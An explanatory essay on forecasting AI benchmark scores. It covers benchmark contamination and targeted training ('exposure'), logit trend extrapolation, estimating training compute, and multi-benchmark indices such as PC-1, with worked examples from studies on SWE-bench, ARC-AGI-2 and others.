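*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many questions with the same meaning as test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had tried hard to filter them out. Fine-tuning on a realistic number of these duplicates raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark. In controlled experiments, duplicates raised scores on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, by up to 22 points, while scores on a control benchmark barely changed. Duplicates of questions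 from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, also raised scores on another programming benchmark, HumanEval.

Developers can produce a similar effect through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an environment is a set of tasks together with the software that runs and marks the model's attempts. To build one that resembles SWE-bench Verified, a developer could pair old bug reports from other software projects with tests of the repair. The model would get used to the same tools, style of bug report and kind of hidden test. Outsiders can't easily tell how common this is. Even when a company lists the capabilities it optimised for, the list doesn't show how closely the training tasks resembled a given benchmark. Wang and Heckel's results suggest that the effect can be large in small open models trained on mathematics, but they don't provide an estimate for coding or for frontier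 models.

### A simple model of the distortion

A forecaster can represent all of these effects with one extra term:

logit(score) = ability + exposure

Exposure is any training that raises a model's score on the public benchmark without raising its score on an equally hard test that nobody trained for. It includes training on leaked questions or near-duplicates of them, and practice with the test's format. If random guessing scores above zero or the highest achievable score is below 100%, the forecaster should rescale the scores before comparing them.

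Suppose scores on a benchmark start at 30%, a logit of −0.85, with no exposure. Each year, ability adds 1.0 to the logit and exposure adds 0.4. After two years, the logit on the public test is −0.85 + 2.0 + 0.8 = 1.95, or 88%. The logit on the unseen test is −0.85 + 2.0 = 1.15, or 76%.

| Year | Public test | Unseen test | Gap in points | Exposure in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 | 0 |
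| 1 | 63.5% | 53.8% | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 87.6% | 76.0% | 11.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 96.6% | 89.6% | 7.0 | 1.2 |

The gap shrinks in the third year because the public score has little room left to rise, even though exposure is still growing. A narrowing gap in points is therefore not evidence that developers have stopped targeting the test.

These amounts are realistic. The 7-point lead on MMLU equals about 0.3 logits for a model scoring around 60%, and the 19-point lead on GSM8K equals about 0.8 logits for one scoring around 50%. However, both leads are one-off differences between two groups of models, so they don't show how fast exposure grows each year.

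The effect on a forecast depends on how exposure changes over time. If exposure is constant, every score is too high by the same number of logits, and the slope is still correct. If exposure grows steadily, the slope is too steep. In the example, the public trend rises by 1.4 logits a year, while ability rises by 1.0.

A single leak of test questions can look like a jump in the frontier series. Suppose the leak gives one model an extra 0.8 logits but doesn't help later models. If ability grows by 1.0 logit a year, a model that doesn't benefit from the leak needs about ten months to match the record. The series stays flat until then, and a forecaster could mistake this pattern for a breakthrough followed by a slowdown. If the leak helps all later models too, the series continues at its old slope from a higher level, but a line fitted across the jump will be too steep.

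The statistical model is only approximate, particularly for leaked answers. Suppose a fifth of the questions leaked and AI models answer all of those correctly. An AI model with a true score of 30% then gains 0.61 logits, while one with a true score of 76% gains 0.28. A leak of constant size therefore flattens the trend slightly, whereas a constant exposure would leave the slope unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the AIME 2025 test, also provide some indirect evidence on whether exposure grows. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that 98% of post-trained open models with a given training compute should score below. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, curves fitted to one period's models also fitted the next period's well, through to early 2025. On the hardest MATH problems, later models tended to beat the curve. So exposure probably wasn't growing much on the first four, unless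 something else offset it. On MATH, exposure could have been growing or training methods could have improved, and the curve can't show which.

### Which forecasts should include exposure

Forecasters have to include the effect of exposure when predicting the public score, but leave it out when predicting ability. In the example, the same evidence suggests that the public score will reach 90% about two years and two months after the start, and that models will solve 90% of equally hard, unseen tasks after just over three years.

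Extending the old line may give the wrong forecast for the public score, because exposure may not keep growing at the same rate. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, extra practice helped the newer models much less than the older ones, which suggests that its benefit levels off. If exposure stopped growing after year 2 in the example, the public score in year 3 would be 95.0% instead of 96.6%. The slope would fall from 1.4 to 1.0 logits a year even though ability kept improving at the same rate. Exposure could also grow faster, for instance if a benchmark becomes popular and more developers start training for it.

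### Ways to remove exposure

One option is to give the same models a fresh test of equal difficulty and subtract the logit of each model's fresh score from the logit of its public score. The fresh test has to examine the same ability in an unfamiliar form so that the difference reflects practice at the format as well as leaked answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the form by adding and removing lettered options. The test also has to be fairly large, because with 200 questions on each test, the 0.8-logit gap in year 2 would have a standard error of about 0.27, and the true exposure could be from about 0.3 to 1.3 logits. Running older models on the fresh test, if their developers still offer them, would also show how exposure has grown.

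Another option is equal fine-tuning, but outsiders can't apply it to most closed models, including most of those that set frontier scores. They don't have the parameters, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt note that some commercial providers don't make fine-tuning easy. Providers that sell fine-tuning as a service decide how it works, so models from different companies may not get equal practice. Many newer benchmarks also come without training questions. Wang and Heckel's method doesn't need them, but it still requires changing the model's parameters, and it is poorly suited to writing code, where agreement between attempts doesn't reliably show that they are correct.

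The third option is to compare the trend with one on a benchmark that developers don't target. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* recommends reporting a control benchmark from the same domain, on which the model already scores well above chance. If the public test rises by 1.4 logits a year and the control by 1.0, the difference of 0.4 is an estimate of the gain from growing exposure. This method needs only published scores, so it is usually the easiest correction for closed models. But the two benchmarks may respond differently to the same gain in ability, and the control may benefit from the targeted training too, as HumanEval did from practice on MBPP. A control also stops being useful once developers start to target it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* made a rough comparison of this kind and found no significant sign of optimising for the test.

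### Whether targeted training builds real ability

These corrections treat gains that are specific to the test as a distortion. The main objection is that practice is how models learn useful skills. A model that has repaired thousands of bugs in realistic projects has practised the job itself, and it would be odd to subtract that gain from its ability to repair bugs. (Whether benchmark scores predict performance in real work is a separate question.)

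*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) provides evidence on both sides. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the closest matches. They used the benchmarks' training questions as the target, and removed overlap with the test questions from one of their two collections of web text. The table shows average scores on that collection for models with seven billion parameters:

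| How the researchers chose the training data | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| similar to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| similar to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| standard quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Targeting the ten benchmarks raised the average score on them by 1.7 points over the standard filter and lowered the average on the other benchmarks by 2.1 points. Because the ten already cover subjects from science to common sense, this is strong evidence against treating a rise on a few popular benchmarks as a rise in general ability.

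Targeting the 39 benchmarks worked better. On the ten benchmarks not targeted, the resulting model slightly outperformed the one trained on data from the standard filter. With the second collection of web text, its advantage on those ten was 0.7 points. In a smaller experiment, targeting up to five benchmarks brought little benefit on unseen tasks, but adding more produced steady gains. Broad targeting can therefore improve performance on tasks it doesn't target, though its advantage over the standard filter was modest.

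The other results fit this pattern only in part. Training on MBPP improved performance on HumanEval, a very similar task, but the gains on MuSR didn't transfer to the control benchmark. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its advantage after every model had received training aimed at the test, while most of the other fine-tuned models lost theirs. Most of this evidence comes from small models. Frontier developers train on far more varied tasks, so more of their gains may transfer.

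A forecaster who is unsure how much of the apparent exposure is transferable skill can count part of it as ability. In the worked example, if half is counted this way, ability grows by 1.2 logits a year and exposure by 0.2. The predicted public score after two years is still 88%, but the predicted score on the unseen test is 83% instead of 76%.

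## Extrapolating one benchmark from release dates or estimated compute

The simplest forecast extrapolates the frontier scores on a single benchmark, usually plotted against the models' release dates or training compute. Release dates are public. Compute has a clearer connection with performance, but outsiders have to estimate it.

### Fitting a line to release dates

The fit takes six steps.

1. List the frontier series, keeping to one version of the test and, if possible, one harness.
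2. Divide each score by the ceiling. If random guessing earns points, first subtract the guessing score from both.
3. Take the logit of each result.
4. Fit a straight line to the logits by least squares, with the release date as the explanatory variable.
5. Extend the line to the date in question, turn the logit back into a fraction with 1/(1 + e^−logit), and undo step 2.
6. Repeat the fit on many resampled versions of the series to get a range.

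A score of zero has no logit, which is a problem on new and difficult benchmarks. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the correct and incorrect counts, so a model with k correct answers out of n gets ln((k + 0.5)/(n − k + 0.5)).

Suppose the frontier score was 20% at the start and 45% a year later. With a ceiling of 100%, the logits are −1.39 and −0.20, so the line rises by 1.19 a year. After another year at that rate, the logit is 0.98, which corresponds to a score of 73%. The line reaches 85%, a logit of 1.73, about 2.6 years after the first score.

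With a ceiling of 90%, the two scores become 22% and 50% of the reachable range, with logits of −1.25 and 0. The next year's logit is 1.25, which is 78% of the reachable range, or a published score of 70%. A published score of 85% is 94% of the reachable range, and the line reaches it about 3.3 years after the first score.

| Years after the first score | Straight line through raw scores | S-curve, 100% ceiling | S-curve, 90% ceiling |
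|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 70% | 73% | 70% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 83% |
| 4 | 120% | 97% | 88% |

The straight line reaches 85% at the same time as the S-curve with a 100% ceiling, because an S-curve is nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. A forecaster looking only a few months ahead in that range can use the straight line without converting scores to logits. The line gives impossible scores at the ends, with −5% for the year before the first score and 120% for year 4.

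Changing the ceiling moves the forecast for year 2 by only three points but moves the predicted date of reaching 85% by almost eight months. Forecasts of when a benchmark will reach a high score are therefore much more sensitive to the ceiling than forecasts of next year's score.

The usual method for step 6 is a bootstrap. The forecaster draws models at random from the series, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the series, then refits the line and records the forecast. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the forecasts gives a rough 95% range. This doesn't work with two points, since half of the samples contain the same model twice.

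In the example, the forecaster can at least work out the error that comes from having a limited number of questions. On n questions, the standard error of a logit is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)). The forecast for year 2 is twice the second logit minus the first, so its standard error is

√(4 × SE₁² + SE₀²)

where SE₀ and SE₁ belong to the first and second scores. With 500 questions this comes to 0.21 logits, and the 95% range for year 2 is 64% to 80%. With 100 questions it is 51% to 87%. Neither range allows for the possibility that progress speeds up or slows down.

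Ranges for dates are lopsided because the time to reach a score is the remaining distance divided by the slope. If the slope in the example could be 0.3 higher or lower, the frontier would reach 85% between 2.1 and 3.5 years from now, which is 0.5 years before the central date at the earliest and 0.9 years after it at the latest. Pimpale and colleagues, whose forecasts first predicted a general measure of ability, drew 10,000 bootstrap samples and found a longer tail of late dates on all three benchmarks.

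### What early scores on ARC-AGI-2 could have shown

ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to the first ARC-AGI benchmark of visual puzzles. The best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026 and 92.5% in July 2026. The first rise was 5.2 logits in nine months, or 6.9 logits a year, almost six times as steep as the line in the worked example.

In May 2025 the benchmark was about two months old, so a forecaster had only a few scores near zero. Suppose the test has 120 tasks, and that the best model two months earlier had solved one, two or three of them. The lines through that score and the 3.0% give very different forecasts:

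| Tasks solved two months earlier | Score | Slope in logits per year | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 7.8 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 3.6 | 32% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.1 | 7% |

A difference of two solved tasks moves the forecast from near-total failure to near-total success. The logit of a 3% score on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 0.53, compared with 0.18 for a score of 45%, and extrapolating nine months ahead from a two-month base magnifies that error. A straight line through the raw scores would have been steadier but badly wrong. With a starting score of 1.7%, it gives 9% for February.

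*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted curves only to scores at least five points above chance, because lower scores varied so much that they disturbed the fit. By that rule, a forecaster in May 2025 had no usable data on ARC-AGI-2.

The alternative is to borrow a slope from another benchmark. The frontier on SWE-Bench Pro later rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or 3.9 logits a year, though copied answers account for some unknown part of the rise. At that pace, ARC-AGI-2 would have reached 36% by February 2026, which is closer than the raw straight-line forecast but still 48 points too low. Nobody knew the SWE-Bench Pro slope in May 2025. A sensible forecast at the time would have allowed for slopes from about 1 to 8 logits a year, which together imply almost any score.

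By February 2026 the series had a measurable slope, but the forecast now depended on the assumed ceiling. Extending a straight line through the first two raw scores gives 130% for July. Extending the line in logits gives 99% with a ceiling of 100%, or 94.5% with a ceiling of 95%. The actual score was 92.5%. The apparent slope fell from 6.9 to 1.9 logits a year, but a forecaster could not have told from these scores alone whether progress had slowed or the test had run out of solvable tasks.

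So for perhaps a few months, while frontier scores were somewhere between 3% and 85%, they were useful for estimating the slope and the ceiling didn't yet matter much. When scores rise this fast, a forecaster may get only one or two new frontier scores in that period.

### From dates to compute

More compute usually makes a model better, whereas a later release date doesn't by itself. A curve based on compute might therefore stay accurate when one based on dates doesn't, for instance if developers suddenly spend less on training. To use the compute curve, the forecaster has to predict how much compute future models will use and convert that into a score.

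Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work in which the compute of large training runs doubled about every nine months. That is a factor of 2.5 a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. If compute alone had caused the rise on SWE-Bench Pro, each tenfold increase in compute would have had to add nearly ten logits, more than the distance from 1% to 99%. Even if compute has grown faster recently, most of such a rise must come from better training methods, more targeted data, better harnesses or leaks. A trend in release dates includes all of these, but a trend in compute leaves them out unless they grow in step with compute.

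David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) was an early study of extrapolation from compute. Owen modelled scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 varied tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, he could predict the aggregate score but not the scores on individual tasks.

Averaging explains much of this. If the error on each task has a standard deviation of 15 points and the errors are independent, the error on an average of 25 tasks has a standard deviation of 3 points. On a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, errors only partly average out, because its 500 problems are all of one kind. A model that is unexpectedly good at repairing Python projects will beat the forecast on most of them.

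Owen also replaced each model's training compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than is optimal for a given amount of compute, because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model has used more compute than its performance suggests, and the adjustment corrects for this. It requires the number of parameters and training tokens.

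### How outsiders estimate training compute

If both numbers are public, the calculation is easy. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training compute in FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This formula works for most open models, but the EU training-data summaries are too vague to supply the parameter and token counts for closed ones.

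A different calculation starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time

In AXRP's podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla says that his team at Epoch AI estimates compute by trying to find out which cluster a developer used, which type of chip and for how long, often with "a lot of guesswork". Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, says that papers often don't report compute straightforwardly and that the database records how confident each estimate is.

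Uncertainties in the inputs compound, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer trained a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieved 40% of that speed. The total is 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the number of chips could be anywhere from 15,000 to 25,000, the share of peak speed from 30% to 50%, and the training time from 60 to 120 days. The low values together give 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the high values give 1.3 × 10²⁶, more than five times as much.

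If a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 logits to a benchmark score, a 5.6-fold increase adds 1.1 logits. Uncertainty in the compute estimate alone could then mean that a predicted score of 50% is anything from 36% to 64%.

Random errors in the compute estimates also make the fitted curve too flat, because they spread the models out along the compute axis without changing their scores. If the true values of log10 compute have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, the fitted slope is about 20% too small. Extrapolating from it will underestimate the scores of larger models.

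When the hardware is secret too, researchers sometimes estimate training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI did this for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a study of compute trends in China. Epoch describes these estimates as more speculative than most and kept them out of its main dataset. A benchmark forecaster can't use them, because compute figures derived from scores will correlate with scores whether or not compute affects performance.

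Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much a company spent on computing would have to guess the share that went into one model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

Version numbers used to be a rough guide to scale. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new generation of GPT was about 100 times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern, but OpenAI broke it. For the closed models of 2026, forecasters usually don't know the parameter count, token count or hardware details, and they have no dependable substitute for them.

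Even an exact figure for pre-training compute would omit part of what determines today's scores. When Pimpale and colleagues compared release date and compute as inputs, they counted only pre-training compute, leaving out post-training and the compute a model uses while answering. Both matter more since developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

### The best scores at each level of compute

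Open models provide much better data, because their parameter and token counts are usually known. Zhang and colleagues, who also ran the AIME 2025 shift test, collected scores for about 5,000 existing open models and evaluated more than 2,000 others themselves. Many of these are variants that different people made by further training the same base model, so they have the same pre-training compute but differ in their later training.

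Zhang and colleagues' curve marks the 98th percentile of the scores at each level of compute and has the formula

q = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, y₀ is the lowest score the curve allows, y₀ + L is the highest, and a and β set the curve's position and steepness. The fit estimates the highest score as well as the steepness. The fitting procedure penalises a score one point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score one point below it, so that the curve follows the top of the data.

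The researchers preferred this percentile to the highest score because it depends less on single outliers and on how many models people submit. The choice is sensible, but it means the curve doesn't forecast the frontier score. If 1,000 models share a level of compute, about 20 should score above the curve.

The estimates for models with 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training are:

| Benchmark | 98th-percentile score | Did the curve hold for later models? |
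|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | mostly |
| BBH | 70.0% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | yes |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.9% | no |
| MuSR | 53.5% | yes |
| GPQA | 42.4% | yes |

When Zhang and colleagues checked each period's curve on the next period's models, the coverage error stayed within 2% on the four benchmarks marked "yes". Coverage error is the share of new models that fell below the curve minus the intended 98%. If 96.5% of them fell below it, the error is −1.5 points, whether the others beat the curve by one point or by thirty. An error within 2% therefore doesn't mean that the forecast was within two points of the right score.

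Coverage also can't exceed 100%, so the coverage error is never above +2 points, however high the curve is. Even a flat line at a score of 100% would pass. Coverage can therefore show only that a curve is too low, and a second measure is needed to detect curves that are too high. For this, Zhang and colleagues used the same lopsided penalty as in the fit, and it was also stable on those four benchmarks.

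Knowing a model's compute improved the results moderately. On the next period's models, the S-curve had an average coverage error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, and its penalty was about 21% lower. A more flexible curve did no better than the S-curve on new models.

Mathematics was the main exception, and the curve for the hardest MATH problems rose mainly among models trained with a lot of compute. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated 98th-percentile score on these problems for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. The corresponding estimate for MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%, although that benchmark's curve in compute was stable. This is possible because developers can train a model of the same size on more text, which uses more compute and can raise its score without shifting the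 curve.

These results have two restrictions that matter a great deal to a forecaster: the tests over time used only open models, and Zhang and colleagues limited them to levels of compute that appeared in both periods, to avoid extrapolation. They checked whether models of a familiar size released in the next three months or so would score below a curve based on models from the previous three. Frontier forecasts, however, concern models with more compute than any before them. The researchers later compared the curves with new open models released up to March 2026. The curves remained an upper limit except in mathematics, but this again shows only that they weren't too low.

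The evidence is weaker for closed frontier models. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with estimated compute, but Zhang and colleagues found no such pattern on MATH or on a mock version of the AIME competition. Reasoning training may have raised mathematics scores so much that differences in pre-training no longer showed, although errors in the compute estimates could also have hidden a relationship.

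### Evidence that scores on single tasks are hard to predict

Pre-training loss falls very regularly as developers add compute, but the idea that benchmark scores also follow compute smoothly has long run into problems. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines where that regularity is lost between pre-training loss and a multiple-choice score.

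The study tested five families of open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high when the probabilities were rescaled so that the listed options added up to one. Scoring answers as right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

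The wrong options make accuracy hard to forecast. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over words that aren't among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 4% and the tempting one 5%, so it gets the question wrong even though it is better at predicting the right answer. To forecast accuracy, a forecaster has to predict how both probabilities change, and the wrong answer's probability follows compute much less regularly.

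This explains a good deal about older tests. It applies less directly to a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, which has no answer options.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) plotted scores from an earlier study of 46 tasks against pre-training loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved in the smooth, predictable way that the formulas assume. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

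The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study with some of the same training data, and three of them behaved differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

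### How far the findings conflict

Most of the apparent contradiction between these results and the stable curves comes from what the researchers measured. Lourie and colleagues followed base models straight from pre-training, while Zhang and colleagues looked at the best results after post-training. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models with more compute often scored lower than smaller ones. The best scores in a large group of models can rise steadily even while individual models' scores go up and down, because somebody usually finds a way to get a good score out of a capable base model.

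The definitions also differ. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation. They classed sudden S-shaped rises as irregular because such curves are hard to extrapolate from their lower end. Zhang and colleagues fitted S-curves and tested them where they already had data. An S-curve can fit a completed rise very well and still be useless for forecasting from its first few per cent, as ARC-AGI-2 shows.

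The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues drew their main results from the six tests on the second version of a public leaderboard. When they repeated the analysis on the first version, only MMLU showed a clear relationship between compute and the top scores in the later period. The other tests had levelled off, perhaps because they were old or contaminated.

Researchers still disagree about extrapolating single benchmarks. According to Lourie and colleagues, forecasters have to check each task for a regular trend before relying on one, and usually won't find one. Their data come from two studies of small models, and they acknowledge that better methods may help. The work on stable curves doesn't refute this advice, because it didn't extrapolate to larger models.

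### What a developer can predict from its own runs

A developer has several advantages. It knows the exact compute, can keep the training data the same from one model to the next, and can train as many small models as it can afford. Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, measured how well this goes in 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. Their formula is

−ln Q = A / C^α

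where Q is the score after adjustment for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. If compute doubles every nine months, that is about two years of growth.

Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. Errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K. A more flexible formula fitted the smaller runs better but predicted the larger ones worse, with an average error of 2.5 points, so a close fit to past scores is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

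They also compared their direct approach with one that first predicts a loss on the benchmark and then converts it into a score, as Meta did for Llama 3. The two-step approach had errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points, roughly three times the direct approach's 1.5, because mistakes in the first step carry over into the second. OpenAI had earlier reported successfully predicting GPT-4's average result on a set of HumanEval programming problems from models with as little as a thousandth of the compute, but noted that results on individual problems could still get worse with scale.

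If compute grows by the same factor every year, applying the formula to the worked example's scores of 20% and 45% gives 67% in year 2 instead of 73%, and 85% after 3.3 years instead of 2.6. The new curve is also S-shaped with a ceiling of 100%, but it approaches the ceiling more slowly. Two scores are too few to determine which curve is right, and choosing the new one delays the date for 85% as much as lowering the original curve's ceiling to 90% does.

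Krajewski and colleagues list limits on their result. They measured models straight from pre-training, and post-training can change the scores considerably. The fits were unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which differs by benchmark. They also report average errors but don't test any ranges for individual forecasts.

Most importantly for an outsider, the curves hold only for a fixed mixture of training data. When the team trained similar models with the same compute on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, scores on general knowledge still rose predictably, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at the level of guessing. A developer knows when it changes the data and can rerun its small experiments. An outsider who plots frontier models from several companies sees only a point off the curve, and has to decide without the data whether it is an outlier or the start of a new trend.

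## Forecasting through an index built from many benchmarks

An outsider who extrapolates a single benchmark may have only two or three usable frontier scores, and one unusual model can change the slope of the trend. Other benchmarks can help, because a model that does well on science questions usually does well on mathematics and coding too. A forecaster can combine many scores into one number for general ability, extrapolate that number, and convert the result into a predicted score on the original benchmark.

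### Why scores on different benchmarks move together

Training with more compute and better data tends to improve a model at most tasks. Many benchmarks also require the same skills, such as following instructions and reasoning in several steps. Scores sometimes rise together for reasons that have less to do with ability. For example, a developer who trains a model on multiple-choice exercises will raise its scores on every multiple-choice benchmark.

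Principal component analysis measures how much the scores have in common. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from one model to the next. This sum is the first principal component, or PC-1. If T benchmarks have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation r, PC-1 accounts for this share of the total variance:

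(1 + (T − 1) × r) / T

If every pair of eight benchmarks has a correlation of 0.77, the first principal component (PC-1) accounts for 80% of the variance in scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tested 77 open base models on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They found that PC-1 accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three components together for about 97%.

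The share depends heavily on which models are in the table. Ruan and colleagues' models ranged from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, and a range that wide makes general ability look dominant. Suppose the logit of each score is the sum of general ability and a benchmark-specific part with a standard deviation of 0.5. If general ability has a standard deviation of 1 across the models, two benchmarks will have a correlation of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Among frontier models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 0.3, which would lower the correlation to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.25), or 0.26. A common factor can therefore be strong across all models but weak among the few that set frontier scores.

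A human-preference rating, such as Chatbot Arena's, also gives a single number. It needs no benchmark runs and can keep rising after benchmarks saturate. But a rating has meaning only relative to the other models on the site at the time, and it partly reflects which style of answer visitors like. Pimpale and colleagues compared the ratings with PC-1 and found an R² of 0.74, so either measure accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the other.

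### Predicting one benchmark from others

Earlier researchers had noticed the common factor, and Ruan and colleagues turned it into a forecasting method. They take the first three principal components, S₁ to S₃, and fit

logit(score) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + constant

for whichever benchmark they want to predict. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, PC-1 rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, which is why compute alone predicts poorly across families. The formula avoids this problem because it uses only scores, so it also works for closed models whose compute nobody outside the company knows.

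The researchers fitted the method to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. It predicted well, and much better than a curve based on compute, even on tasks that others had called emergent, where the weaker models scored little better than guessing. The method was also fitted to only clearly weaker models to predict how GPT-4 would do on two collections of agent tasks, which require a model to act over many steps. That result is less certain, because the test set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection and only GPT-4 for the other.

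In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues preregistered their predictions by publishing the fitted formulas before the models they would test them on came out. Four months later they collected 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that the formulas still predicted the scores accurately. The same team made and checked the predictions, but it couldn't have tuned the formulas to models that hadn't been released yet.

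Each of these predictions started from the new model's own scores on standard benchmarks. They show that the relationship between benchmarks held for four months, but none of them forecast in May how capable Llama 3.1 would be. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't account for contamination. If newer models had seen more of the standard test questions than older ones, the newer models' components would be too high, and so would the predictions for any benchmark that hadn't leaked.

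### Six routes from a date or compute to a score

To forecast a future model's benchmark score from a general measure, the forecaster also has to predict that measure. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast benchmark scores. Two use an S-curve to predict the score directly from release date or compute. The other four first use a straight line to predict a Chatbot Arena rating or PC-1, then use an S-curve to convert it into a score.

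They tested all six methods on 38 open models and the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard, including BBH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. To predict each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups. Only frontier models counted towards the error. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) in percentage points. Squaring the errors before averaging them gives large misses extra weight.

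| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Both intermediate measures reduced the error of forecasts based on release dates. For forecasts based on compute, PC-1 helped a little and the rating made the error much worse. The paper doesn't explain this, but ratings depend a good deal on post-training, which the compute figures leave out.

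Release date did well here, although it is a poor predictor of an arbitrary model's score. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models, not only those on the frontier, the error was 14.6 points from release date, 10.2 from compute, 8.0 from the rating and 6.8 from PC-1. Developers release small, weak models all the time, so release date predicts the best available model's score better than it predicts any one model's.

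The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and two other agent benchmarks used the method that had come second, which goes from date to Chatbot Arena rating to benchmark score. They could not use compute because public figures were lacking. They did not use PC-1 because many frontier models lack some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate it, while almost all have a Chatbot Arena rating.

Two models from their data illustrate the calculation. GPT-4 Turbo, which they date to November 2023, had a rating of 1256 and solved 17.1% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple harness. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a rating of 1335 and solved 34.2%.

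1. The rating rose by 79 points in 1.11 years, or 71 a year, so it should reach about 1409 by January 2026.
2. The logit of the score rose from −1.58 to −0.65, or 0.0117 for each rating point.
3. Another 74 rating points bring the logit to 0.21, which is a score of 55%.

This is close to the 54% that Pimpale and colleagues got for simple tools from their full data. But with only two models, the rating cancels out, and a line fitted directly from date to logit also gives 55%. The rating can improve the forecast only because the conversion in the second step can use every model that has both a rating and a score, including models that were never on the frontier. Using those models assumes that frontier models follow the same conversion curve as the rest.

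### How much the backtest can show

The paper doesn't state how many frontier models the backtest contains, but the scores in its appendix allow a rough count. On MMLU-Pro, about four models released after the first group set a new record. On MuSR, at most one did, because a DeepSeek model from January 2024 scored 51% and no later model in the set got above 46%.

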